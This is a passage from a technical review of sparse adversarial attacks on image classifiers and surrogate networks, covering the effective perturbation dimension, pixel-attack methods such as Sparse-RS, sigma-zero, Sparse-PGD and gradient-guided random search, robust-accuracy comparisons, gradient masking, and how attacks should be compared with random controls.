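A network's *sensitivity profile* lists how strongly its output responds, to first order, to each input on its own. For a classifier, the sensitivity s_i is the slope of the margin with respect to input i, ignoring the sign. A network with thousands of outputs has thousands of slopes per input, and s_i is the Euclidean length of that list. Roy and colleagues summarise the profile in one number, the *effective perturbation dimension*:

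d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²)

d_eff is roughly the number of inputs that account for the sensitivity. If only one input has any effect, d_eff is 1. If two inputs have equal effects and the rest have none, it is (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2, and for 100 equally sensitive inputs it is 100. Sensitivities of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 64/20 = 3.2. Economists use its inverse, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

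Let s_max be the largest sensitivity. An attack that moves only that input, by e, changes the output by e × s_max. No perturbation of L2 size e, however dense, can change it by more than e × √(Σs_i²). The ratio of the two has a lower limit:

s_max × Σs_i ≥ Σs_i², because s_max is at least as large as every s_i

s_max / √(Σs_i²) ≥ √(Σs_i²) / Σs_i = 1/√d_eff

The best single-input attack therefore does at least 1/√d_eff of the upper bound on the damage a dense attack can do. This is at least half the bound if d_eff is 4, and at least a tenth if d_eff is 100.

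A low d_eff guarantees that a single-input attack is relatively effective, but such an attack can also be effective when d_eff is high. Suppose one input has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 3,071 have 0.01 each. Then d_eff is 769, which guarantees that a single-input attack achieves at least 3.6 percent of the bound, but the attack actually achieves 87 percent. Roy and colleagues describe d_eff as directly indicating how many inputs an attacker must change to do substantial damage, but in this example it overstates that number by a factor of hundreds.

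Roy and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not extend to √(k/d_eff) for k inputs. With one sensitivity of 1 and ten of 0.2, d_eff is 6.4. By that formula, the best six inputs would achieve at least 97 percent of the bound, but they achieve only 93 percent. The formula fails because d_eff depends on the plain sum of the sensitivities as well as the sum of their squares, while the damage depends only on the squares.

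### What the number leaves out

Multiplying every sensitivity by 1,000 leaves d_eff unchanged, so d_eff must be used with a measure of overall sensitivity. A network can depend on a single input and still respond too weakly for anyone to do harm by changing that input.

The value of d_eff also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose all 102 inputs of a heat-exchanger network are equally sensitive when measured in standard deviations, so that d_eff is 102. Converting the inputs to metres per second, kelvin and watts per square metre, with the standard deviations that Roy and colleagues give, lowers d_eff to 1.04 without changing the network. This happens because one metre per second is an enormous change in velocity, while one watt per square metre is a negligible change in heat flux. A value of d_eff is meaningful only if a change of one unit is equally plausible, or equally difficult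 to make, for every input.

In a network with many outputs, each input produces a pattern of changes across the outputs, and s_i measures only the size of that pattern. The patterns from two inputs may reinforce each other, cancel or be perpendicular. A classifier's margin is a single number, so the attacker can choose signs that make all the effects add up, and the best dense attack reaches the bound. But if all the patterns are perpendicular, no dense attack of a given L2 size does more damage than changing only the most sensitive input by the same amount, whatever d_eff is.

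Roy and colleagues limit how far each input may move instead of the total L2 size. Their theory assumes perpendicular patterns, for which a dense attack reaches √(Σs_i²) times the limit. They support this assumption by reporting an average cosine similarity below 0.05 between patterns, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. But small similarities add up over many pairs. With 102 equally sensitive inputs and an average of exactly 0.05, moving every input in the same direction does 2.5 times the damage predicted by the theory. The single-input attack then does about a twenty-fifth of the dense damage, instead of the predicted tenth.

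Finally, the calculation is first-order. Roy and colleagues report that the linear approximation was off by less than 8 percent when they moved inputs by one standard deviation. The approximation is much less accurate for image classifiers when an attacker changes whole pixels.

### A changed pixel is not a small change

A pixel attack is usually allowed to set a pixel to any colour. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73. Changing all 3,072 numbers in the image by 8/255, the usual L-infinity limit, has almost the same L2 size, 1.74. The single-pixel change is confined to three coordinates, so each moves much further, and the slope at the start may be a poor guide to the slope further on.

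*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a few pixels, bounds the resulting error. Let g be the slopes of the margin with respect to one pixel's C channels, v the change to that pixel, and λ a limit on how fast those slopes can change as the pixel moves. Then

|true change in margin − g·v| ≤ λC/2

To prove this, we can follow the pixel from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction t of the way, the slopes have changed by at most λt|v|, so the prediction's error grows at a rate of at most λt|v|². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 bounds the error by λ|v|²/2. Since no channel can change by more than 1, |v|² is at most the number of channels C, which is 3 for a colour image.

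The error bound depends on the square of the change. Changing each channel by one brightness step has a predicted effect 255 times smaller than a full change, but an error bound 65,025 times smaller. For full changes, a pixel is guaranteed to lower the margin only if the gradient's predicted drop exceeds λC/2. We can't tell from the bound how often that happens, because λ is unknown and common networks have kinks where the slope jumps.

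To measure the error directly, the study ran a search on held-out images and stopped it just before step 1,000. For images on which the search had not yet succeeded, the study compared the predicted and true effects of changing each remaining pixel to the colour indicated by the gradient. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist dense attacks, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28, so the predictions accounted for at most about 8 percent of the variation in the true effects. The correlation ranged from −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks and was −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

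These conditions are unfavorable to the gradient. The images had already been through almost 1,000 steps, so the search had probably used up the easy gains. On the same nine CIFAR-10 networks, proposals guided by the gradient beat blind ones by a factor of 2.9 to 10.8 before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 before step 1,000. The correlations may well be higher on unmodified images.

The predictions were often least reliable for the pixels with the steepest slopes. On one ImageNet network, changing the top 0.1 percent of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average but instead raised it by 0.020. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top 0.1 percent lowered the margin by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461. These errors weaken d_eff as a measure of vulnerability to pixel attacks. Slopes are least useful for predicting the effect of a full change at the few pixels whose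 extremely high predicted effects suggest very uneven sensitivity on three of the ImageNet networks.

The effects of changing different pixels are nearly additive. The study compared the effect of changing one new pixel while restoring an old one with the sum of the two separate effects, and found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. Most of the nonlinearity therefore seems to come from the network's response to each individual pixel. A profile built from the measured effects of full changes would probably describe a network's vulnerability to sparse attacks better than one built from slopes, but it requires at least one evaluation per pixel.

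The gradient is somewhat better at choosing a new pixel's colour than at choosing the pixel. Each of the three channels goes to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its slope, so there are eight possible colours. The colour given by these signs was the best of the eight in 26 to 36 percent of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 15 to 23 percent on ImageNet. Chance would give 12.5 percent. Choosing a colour requires only three signs rather than a ranking of all the pixels.

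An experiment with the attack from the same study supports the same conclusion. When the attack gave new pixels random extreme colours, it failed on 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more images, depending on the network. When it proposed pixels at random instead of using the gradient to help choose them, it failed on 0.5 to 1.3 points more. The smaller effect of random proposals doesn't show that location matters less than colour, because the attack kept only changes that worked and so still selected pixels by trial and error.

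### Whether attacks need a few large changes

If a network's sensitivity were concentrated in a few inputs, an attack forced to spread its changes widely should become much weaker. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this with three attacks that limit the L1 size of the perturbation. They fixed that limit at 4 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 20 for ImageNet, and capped how much any single number could change. They measured the spread by applying the d_eff formula to the perturbation itself. By this measure, the ten-pixel perturbation from the earlier examples changes exactly 30 numbers, and coin-toss noise changes 3,072.

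Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the tightest cap on the change to any single input that preserved at least 95 percent of the attack's original success was never above 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80 percent and the effective number of changed inputs nearly tripled. In the most extreme case, a large CIFAR-100 network, the cap was 2/255, so an attack had to change at least 510 inputs to use up its L1 limit. Its success rate still rose slightly, from 97.4 to 98.3 percent. A perfect search could not have done better under the tighter limits, so the original search must have missed some successful perturbations.

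In these networks, then, hundreds of inputs are probably sensitive enough to be useful to an attacker, and an L1 attack can use others in place of the few it normally picks. The result may also be due to generous L1 limits, which would let an attack succeed even if it used some of its allowed change on less sensitive inputs. The result doesn't carry over to attacks that limit the number of changed inputs, because the capped attacks made up for smaller changes by changing more inputs. Networks trained to resist attacks varied more in how much the cap weakened the attack.

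The best choice of inputs to change also depends on how much each one may change. Shirian and colleagues tried cutting finished perturbations down to the cap, which keeps the same inputs but shrinks the changes to them. In some cases, the success rate was 88 percentage points lower than when the attack searched under the cap from the start. In a linear model with equal weights, or with all the weight on one input, an experimenter can choose the inputs and the changes to them separately. In practice, an attacker who can change each input only slightly should often pick different inputs from one who can make larger changes.

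### What makes sensitivity uneven

Some inputs affect a system more than others. In a heat exchanger, the inlet velocity affects the entire flow, while the heat flux at one point on the wall may have little effect. Roy and colleagues prove that a network which closely matches both the outputs and the slopes of the real system also has nearly the same maximum sensitivity. Such a network should respond strongly to the velocity, so a false velocity reading will also change its output a lot. Making the network less sensitive to velocity would make it less accurate.

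But the theorem requires the slopes to match, and ordinary accuracy tests check only the outputs. Two functions can have nearly the same values and very different slopes. The four networks that Roy and colleagues trained had similar errors, between 1.3 and 1.5 percent, but their effective perturbation dimensions ranged from about 1 to about 32. Since all four modeled the same heat exchanger, they cannot all have reproduced its sensitivity profile, so the design of the network must matter too.

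One of the four networks uses a recurrent encoder, which reads the 100 heat-flux values in order, updates an internal state after each one, and passes only the final state to the rest of the network. Later values go through fewer updates, so they can have more influence. If each update kept 90 percent of the old state's influence, the first value would count about 1/34,000 as much as the last, and the effective perturbation dimension of the 100 readings would be 19. At 60 percent, the dimension would be 4. A trained encoder learns how much to keep and doesn't follow such a simple rule, but attacks on this network concentrated on the last few readings.

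Convolutional networks slide the same small filters over the whole image, so their sensitivity to a pixel should depend less on its position. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time still covers some pixels four times and others once or twice. If the filter's weights had random signs, this uneven coverage would lower d_eff by only about 6 percent. The image itself can have a much larger effect. Many units in these networks output zero unless their input is positive, and pooling layers often pass on only the largest value in each patch. A pixel that feeds only inactive units has a slope of zero, and different images leave different units inactive.

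Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that networks are fragile because they base their decisions on a small part of the available information. Their simplest example has d random training points in d dimensions, each with its own label. A classifier that picks the nearest training point tolerates any perturbation up to half the distance between points, which is about 39 for d = 3,072. They compare it with a linear network trained to give each point a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for all others. Each label's score must then be zero at the other 3,071 points, which span every direction but one, so the score can depend only on the remaining direction. The label's own training point has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is only about 1. A perturbation with a length of about 2 is enough to change the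 label, however large d is.

They also argue that the gap between random and worst-case perturbations cannot explain why networks are fragile, because the best possible classifiers have it too. In their example, both the nearest-point classifier and the network tolerate random noise about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbations they tolerate. The network is worse because it tolerates less of both.

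Feature compression explains small attacks better than sparse ones. In this example, the one direction the network uses is random, so its weights roughly follow a bell curve and are spread over all 3,072 inputs. An attacker who changes only the best 30 inputs gets about 16 of the possible 55. Compression makes a network vulnerable to sparse attacks only if the features it keeps depend on few inputs. The theorems also concern simplified networks and artificial data, so they are weak support for calling compression "the root cause".

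### What the chosen pixels reveal about learned features

If a classifier's sensitivity depends on the content of the picture, sparse attacks should change the parts that the classifier uses to recognise objects. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) found a correlation between the pixels that sparse attacks changed and the meaningful features of the image, though only a qualitative one. The thesis also found that networks strongly tend to ignore features that don't help to tell the classes apart. Together, these findings suggest that training makes sensitivity uneven by leaving the network insensitive to much of the picture.

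Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, examined what the changed pixels do in a sparse attack that made a network label a candle as toilet tissue. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a prediction, to the picture before and after the attack. Before the attack, the wick was the critical region for recognising the candle. Some of the changed pixels, which they call "obscuring noise", covered the wick. Others, which they call "leading noise", lay within a shape resembling toilet tissue. They report the same two kinds of noise in a picture of a canoe that a different network labelled as a wing.

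To push the margin below zero, an attack must lower the score of the correct class, raise that of another class, or do both. Obscuring and leading effects therefore follow from the definition of the margin. The location of the pixels responsible is more interesting, because they seem to lie on recognisable features, such as a wick. The evidence for this is two pictures in which Lin and colleagues sorted the pixels by eye. A stronger test would apply each group of pixels separately and measure both scores, then do the same with randomly placed pixels. If covering the wick lowers the candle score much more than covering an equally large part of the background, the attack is using something that the network learned about candles.

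## How sparse attacks are found and how few inputs they need

In a linear model, the best k inputs to change are those that can each lower the margin most. Ranking inputs this way isn't reliable for a neural network, because the effect of changing one pixel can depend on which others have changed. The best pair of pixels may not include the best single pixel, and there are too many sets of pixels to try them all. Finding the smallest set of inputs that makes a network err is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

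NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and the search is probably much easier on trained networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the combined effect of several pixel changes is close to the sum of their separate effects. An attacker can therefore improve a set of pixels by swapping a few at a time, but a smaller or more damaging set may still exist.

Limits on the number of changed pixels also hinder attacks that follow the gradient. Under an L2 or L-infinity limit, such an attack takes many small steps and moves back to the nearest permitted perturbation after each one. Under a limit of 20 pixels, moving back means keeping only the 20 largest changes. A small step makes only tiny changes to pixels outside the current 20, and moving back erases these changes, so the attack can easily get stuck with the pixels it started with.

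### Early methods

Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in 2016. It uses slopes to score how useful changing each input would be, changes the highest-scoring inputs and repeats. It searches over pairs of inputs, which made it too slow for ImageNet pictures, whose 150,528 numbers form 11 billion pairs.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimizes the L1 size of the perturbation instead of the number of inputs changed. It uses an L2 attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then moves the input with the steepest slope until the image reaches the flat boundary, switching to the next steepest whenever an input reaches the edge of its valid range. The real boundary may curve away, so if the label hasn't changed, the attack repeats from the altered image. On CIFAR-10, JSMA changed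 2.4 times as many pixels as SparseFool and took 15.5 times as long.

Keeping pixel values within the valid range is essential. An earlier version that ignored this range fooled the network VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet picture by changing 0.037 percent of the pixels, or about 19 per picture, but many of the new values were impossible colours. Clipping them to the valid range reduced the success rate to 13 percent.

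### Single pixels, chosen and random

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel per image, the sparsest possible attack. They chose the pixel and its new colour by differential evolution, which starts with a population of 400 candidate solutions. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. In each round, the method combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it does better. The attack needs only the network's output probabilities. It used 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average, depending on the CIFAR-10 network.

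Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours, which makes their paper the oldest direct comparison of chosen and random perturbations of equal sparsity. These are the shares of images for which each method changed the label:

| Network | Pixel chosen by differential evolution | Random pixel and colour |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
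| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

The random search did surprisingly well, but the paper gives its budget both as 100 random changes per image and as 80,000 evaluations, the same as for the attack. If an image has an even chance of surviving 100 draws, about 0.7 percent of all combinations of pixel and colour must make the network misclassify it, as many as if every colour worked at about seven of the 1,024 pixels. For 80,000 draws, the share is less than 1 in 100,000. Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" in the first two networks, which follows only if the budget was 100.

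The attack's success also depended on the images, which came from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that the competition site Kaggle had altered with blur, rotation, bad pixels and other changes. The attack succeeded on only 22.6, 35.2 and 31.4 percent of the original test images that the networks classified correctly. Su and colleagues don't report a random search on the original images, but it would probably have done much worse there too.

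Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much location matters by taking successful one-pixel perturbations of CIFAR-10 images and applying the same colour change to a different pixel. The change still worked in 4.9 percent of cases on the small network LeNet and 3.1 percent on a ResNet when moved to a random pixel, and in 33.1 and 31.3 percent when moved to one of the eight adjacent pixels. So location matters a great deal, but the vulnerable area is often a small patch rather than a single pixel. Vargas and Su attribute this to convolutional filters, which combine neighbouring pixels.

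They tried each moved change only once. If every draw had a 3 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 draws would succeed on about 95 percent of these images. A random search can therefore succeed often even when a single random fault rarely does, and even if the search doesn't use failed draws to choose later ones.

### What keeping improvements contributes

Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to an attacker, who may change 20, and that the network errs once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses this example to show how much a search can achieve without any gradient. If the attacker draws 20 new random pixels each time, the chance that a draw succeeds is at most

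(number of ways to pick 10 pixels from 20) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ = 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

This is about one success in 70 million draws. It is a generous bound, and the exact chance is about 1 in 250 million.

Now let the attacker keep the current set and swap one random changed pixel for one random unchanged pixel, accepting the swap only if the margin falls. If the set already contains j helpful pixels, a swap improves it with probability

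(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 attempts to find, the tenth about 45, and all ten together about 300. Pixels are still proposed blindly, so the improvement of more than 200,000 times comes entirely from keeping partial successes.

The example assumes that all helpful pixels lower the margin by the same amount and that the attacker gives them the right colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours (each channel at 0 or 1) works and the attacker picks among them at random, the search takes about 2,400 steps, which is still manageable.

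In the example, 10,000 independent random draws would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of even one success, although one pixel in 20 helps the attack. So even if a random control never succeeds, these pixels may be common, with the network failing only when many of them change together.

### Sparse-RS

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a search of this kind. It starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, sets the same number of new ones to random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if it lowers the margin. It swaps fewer pixels per step as the search goes on. The attack uses only the network's scores, so it does not need the gradient.

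Croce and colleagues analyzed the case of a linear model with inputs that are either 0 or 1. To find k inputs that are all among the m most harmful of d, the search needs on average fewer than

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2)/(m − k)

queries. For 50 inputs among the 5,000 most harmful of 150,528, this is about 9,000. Measuring every weight separately would take around 150,000. The attack saves queries by settling for a good set instead of the best one.

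On ImageNet, with 50 of the 50,176 pixels changed and at most 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of an ordinary VGG network to 1.8 percent and that of a ResNet-50 to 4.2 percent. PGD₀, the best gradient-based attack in the comparison, takes gradient steps and then cuts the perturbation back to the allowed number of pixels. It reduced robust accuracy to 13.0 percent for the VGG and 18.8 percent for the ResNet-50. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 attacks, changing 24 pixels reduced robust accuracy to 14.3 percent with Sparse-RS and 31.3 percent with PGD₀.

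With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every picture, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. The first query is a random draw, and 24 more leave little opportunity to search for especially effective pixels. The network may therefore be quite sensitive to 150 random pixels of extreme colours, which would be easy to test with a random control.

### Sigma-zero

Most attacks fix k and look for a perturbation within that limit. Sigma-zero, by Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, looks for the smallest number of changes that works. The obstacle is that L0 has no useful gradient, because a change counts as one however small it is. Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth sum over all inputs:

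δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, and a change of 0.001 contributes 0.001. For the ten-pixel perturbation with its invisible additions, the smooth count is about 33, although L0 is 3,072.

At each step, the attack follows the gradient of an objective that combines the margin with the smooth count. It clips the image to the valid range and then sets every change below a threshold back to zero. If the image fools the network, the attack raises the threshold to make the perturbation sparser, and if not, it lowers the threshold. It returns the sparsest successful perturbation it found. The attack needs the threshold to produce sparse perturbations. With the smooth count alone, the median perturbation on one CIFAR-10 network changed about 3,000 of the 3,072 numbers, most of them very slightly, compared with 32 for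 the full attack.

Cinà and colleagues count colour values, so one pixel can count as three changes. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist various attacks, the median number of changes needed was 11, 15, 20 and 32. On ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 colour values, the median was 5 for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 3, 13 and 23 for three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The medians include images that the network misclassified from the start, which count as needing no changes. This may be why one of the trained networks has a lower median than the ordinary one.

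In their tests on ImageNet, with up to 100 changed values and the equivalent of 2,000 evaluations, sigma-zero succeeded on 79 to 99.7 percent of images, depending on the network, and Sparse-RS on 46 to 89 percent. Sparse-RS did better in a test that limited the number of changed pixels and gave the attacks a larger computing budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained on dense attacks, with 20 pixels and 10,000 steps, sigma-zero failed on 19 to 37 percent of images and Sparse-RS on 6 to 18 percent. Under a pixel limit, changing all three channels of a pixel counts as one change, and sigma-zero probably doesn't take full advantage of this because it tries to change few channels.

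### Sparse-PGD

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the perturbation into a mask, which determines which pixels change, and a set of values, which determines how they change. The attack keeps a value for every pixel, including those outside the mask, and moves the values in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The mask is harder to update because each entry is 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD therefore gives each pixel a continuous hidden score, adjusts the scores by gradient steps, and puts the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask. Small steps can then add up until a pixel enters the mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

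One version of the attack updates values only at pixels in the mask, which improves the current choice of pixels, while the other updates values at all pixels, which prepares better replacements. Zhong and Liu combine both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each attack for up to 10,000 steps and counts an image as robust only if all three fail.

Sparse-PGD can also be adapted to perturbations with a fixed shape. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing one row of 32 pixels left a robust accuracy of 1.0 percent, and changing one 5 by 5 square left 1.7 percent. The attacker therefore doesn't need to scatter the changed pixels, at least on small images. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues found that changing a 20 by 20 square of 400 pixels, using only the network's scores, fooled VGG on 88 percent of pictures and ResNet on 80 percent. Changing fifty scattered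 pixels did better, so scattering helps considerably on ImageNet.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

Sparse-RS ignores the gradient even when it is informative, and Sparse-PGD follows it even when it is misleading. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced in November 2026, uses the gradient to propose changes and the network's actual response to decide whether to keep them. It has five rules:

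1. Keep a change only if the true margin falls.
2. Choose new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly.
3. Choose pixels to restore with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its slopes, and don't spend further steps adjusting colours.
5. Don't propose a pixel again until the search has accepted a change.

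For the second and third rules, the attack expresses each pixel's score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average, and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). The temperature T is 4 for adding pixels and 1 for restoring them, where a higher score means that a changed pixel is more dispensable. A pixel with z = 4 is therefore 2.7 times as likely as an average one to be added, or 55 times as likely to be restored.

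The temperatures differ because the two rankings aren't equally reliable. A full pixel change is often too large for the gradient to predict its effect. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the ranking of new pixels had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 with their true effects after almost 1,000 steps, while the ranking of pixels to restore had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65. With T = 1, which follows the ranking of new pixels more strictly, the attack failed on 13.0 and 11.0 percent of images on the two networks used for tuning, compared with 7.4 and 7.8 percent with T = 4. At T = 1, it kept proposing the same few pixels with extreme slopes.

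The first rule matters most by far. Without it, GRS accepted every proposal, and the share of unbroken images rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. The fifth rule matters mainly on a few networks. Removing it raised the share of unbroken images by 4.0 points on one CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse attacks, by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three of the ImageNet networks, and by at most 0.4 points elsewhere.

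### Pixel budgets and robust accuracy

The study tested GRS against the ensemble and its members on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at 10,000 steps per attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, where a lower number means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, the table shows the result of the better of its two versions on each network.

| Network | Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
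|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, five trained on L-infinity attacks | 20 | 8.7–10.0 | 5.8–16.3 | 5.2–8.9 | 3.1–8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, four trained on L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8–15.4 | 10.9–18.2 | 4.7–13.7 | 6.4–11.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 20 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
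| ImageNet, three convolutional, trained on L-infinity attacks | 50 | 5.3–10.6 | 6.5–9.5 | 4.2–7.6 | 4.0–7.7 |
| ImageNet, transformer (XCiT), trained on L-infinity attacks | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight of 18 main settings, and in 17 it was either stronger or at most one point weaker. It also needs less computation. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, GRS uses three forward passes per step, while the ensemble uses up to seven for each step its members take. GRS needs the gradient, so Sparse-RS is still the natural choice for an attacker who sees only the scores.

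Robust accuracy falls quickly as the pixel budget grows. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an earlier version of GRS left 21.8 percent of images correctly classified after changing three pixels, 5.8 percent after five, and 0.7 percent after eight. On one of the networks trained on L-infinity attacks, it left 45.2 percent after five pixels, 22.5 percent after ten, and 0.4 percent after thirty. Changing about 1 percent of the pixels is therefore enough to defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on practically every image, and about 3 percent is enough for the network trained on L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, changing 0.1 percent of the pixels defeats the ordinary network on almost every image.

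These attacks change pixels to extreme colours, and a person can usually see the changes. The table compares attacks only with other attacks, so it doesn't include how often ten or fifty random pixels of extreme colours would have fooled the same networks.

### Gradient masking

A white-box attack that does much worse than a black-box one is making poor use of the gradient. This is a common sign of *gradient masking*, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

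The clearest cases of one attack overestimating robustness are two CIFAR-10 networks trained against Sparse-PGD. When allowed to change 20 pixels, the two versions of Sparse-PGD leave 75 to 84 percent of images correctly classified. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, leaves 35 percent on the first network and 61 percent on the second. Testing the first network only with Sparse-PGD would overestimate its robust accuracy by 40 percentage points.

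The gradients of these networks are misleading for choosing pixels. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was −0.29 on one network and −0.13 on the other, so the pixels predicted to be most harmful tended to be less harmful than average. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient at every step, even when the margin doesn't fall.

Zhong and Liu, who observed the same pattern, attribute gradient masking in sparse attacks to the limit on the number of pixels. Cutting a perturbation back to k pixels often moves it far from the direction of the gradient. This can't be the full explanation, because the limit is the same for every network, and Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS on all four networks trained on L2 attacks. The experiments with GRS suggest that the rule for accepting changes matters more. On the more robust of the two masked networks, GRS failed to break 58.0 percent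 of images when it kept only improvements and 87.2 percent when it accepted every change. The gradient and pixel limit were the same in both cases.

It is still unclear why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on that network, since none of the measurements of single changes suggested that the gradient would help. The gradient may contain some information about combinations of pixels that those measurements can't detect.

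### Why one failed attack proves little

A successful attack is easy to verify by running the network on the altered image. A damaging perturbation may still exist after a failed attack, because the search may have been too short, started in a bad place or followed a misleading gradient.

Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD₀. When attacks could change up to 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 61.1 percent under PGD₀ and 85.1 percent under SparseFool. Their ensemble of attacks reduced it to 4.5 percent, showing that the network had almost no robustness even though the other two attacks failed on most images.

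Black-box attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues retested a handwritten-digit classifier whose gradients take too much computation to obtain. With 12 pixels changed, the classifier still labeled 69 percent of 100 test images correctly under an earlier black-box attack, but 45 percent under Sparse-RS. Sparse-RS can overestimate robustness too. Zhong and Liu found that, with 600 of 50,176 pixels changed, an ordinary traffic-sign network still classified 18.0 percent of images correctly under Sparse-RS, but 0.3 percent under Sparse-PGD.

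Combining different attacks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On the less robust of the two masked networks, the ensemble left 35.2 percent of images unbroken and GRS alone left 34.8 percent. Together they left 31.9 percent, because each broke images that the other missed. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 also lowered its result from 34.2 to 32.1 percent. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the images tested, and a longer or better search can lower it. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the stated limit changes the prediction.

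## What it takes to call a vulnerability structural

An experimenter finds that changing a few well-chosen inputs makes a network err, while random perturbations of equal size almost never do. The experimenter concludes that the vulnerability is *structural*, meaning that what the network has learned determines which particular perturbations change its output badly, while typical ones hardly change it. If the network had *general sensitivity* instead, typical random perturbations of that size would do harm too. Roy and colleagues argue this way about their heat-exchanger networks, taking the near-zero success of random perturbations as "confirming that the discovered vulnerabilities are structural".

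The argument that a vulnerability is structural needs four premises. The attack and the random control must be the same size by a relevant measure, come from the same allowed set, and have the same search budget. The changed output must also be wrong for the changed input.

### Testing the premises

Dense noise can't match a sparse attack on L0, so a claim about sparse perturbations needs a sparse control. Two dense perturbations can also match on one measure and differ a lot on another. For example, if Gaussian noise on an ImageNet picture is scaled so that its largest change is 8/255, a typical value changes by only about 1.7/255, because the largest of 150,528 Gaussian values is about 4.6 times the standard deviation. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has the same L-infinity size but 4.6 times the L2 size. Matching the two on L2 instead would make the noise's effect on a linear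 model 4.6 times as large.

A random control with the same limits as the attack can still make smaller changes. For example, an attack might set each channel of a mid-grey pixel to 0 or 1, a change of 0.5, while the control draws each channel uniformly between 0 and 1. Both stay within the valid range and change the same number of pixels, but the control's root-mean-square change is only 0.29 per channel. If an attack uses extreme colours, its control should use them too, so that the changes are the same size.

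The attack often has a much larger search budget than the random control. It may evaluate the network thousands of times, while the control gets a few dozen draws. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 on as many as 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them fooled the network. Random search still fooled it on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large perturbation sizes.

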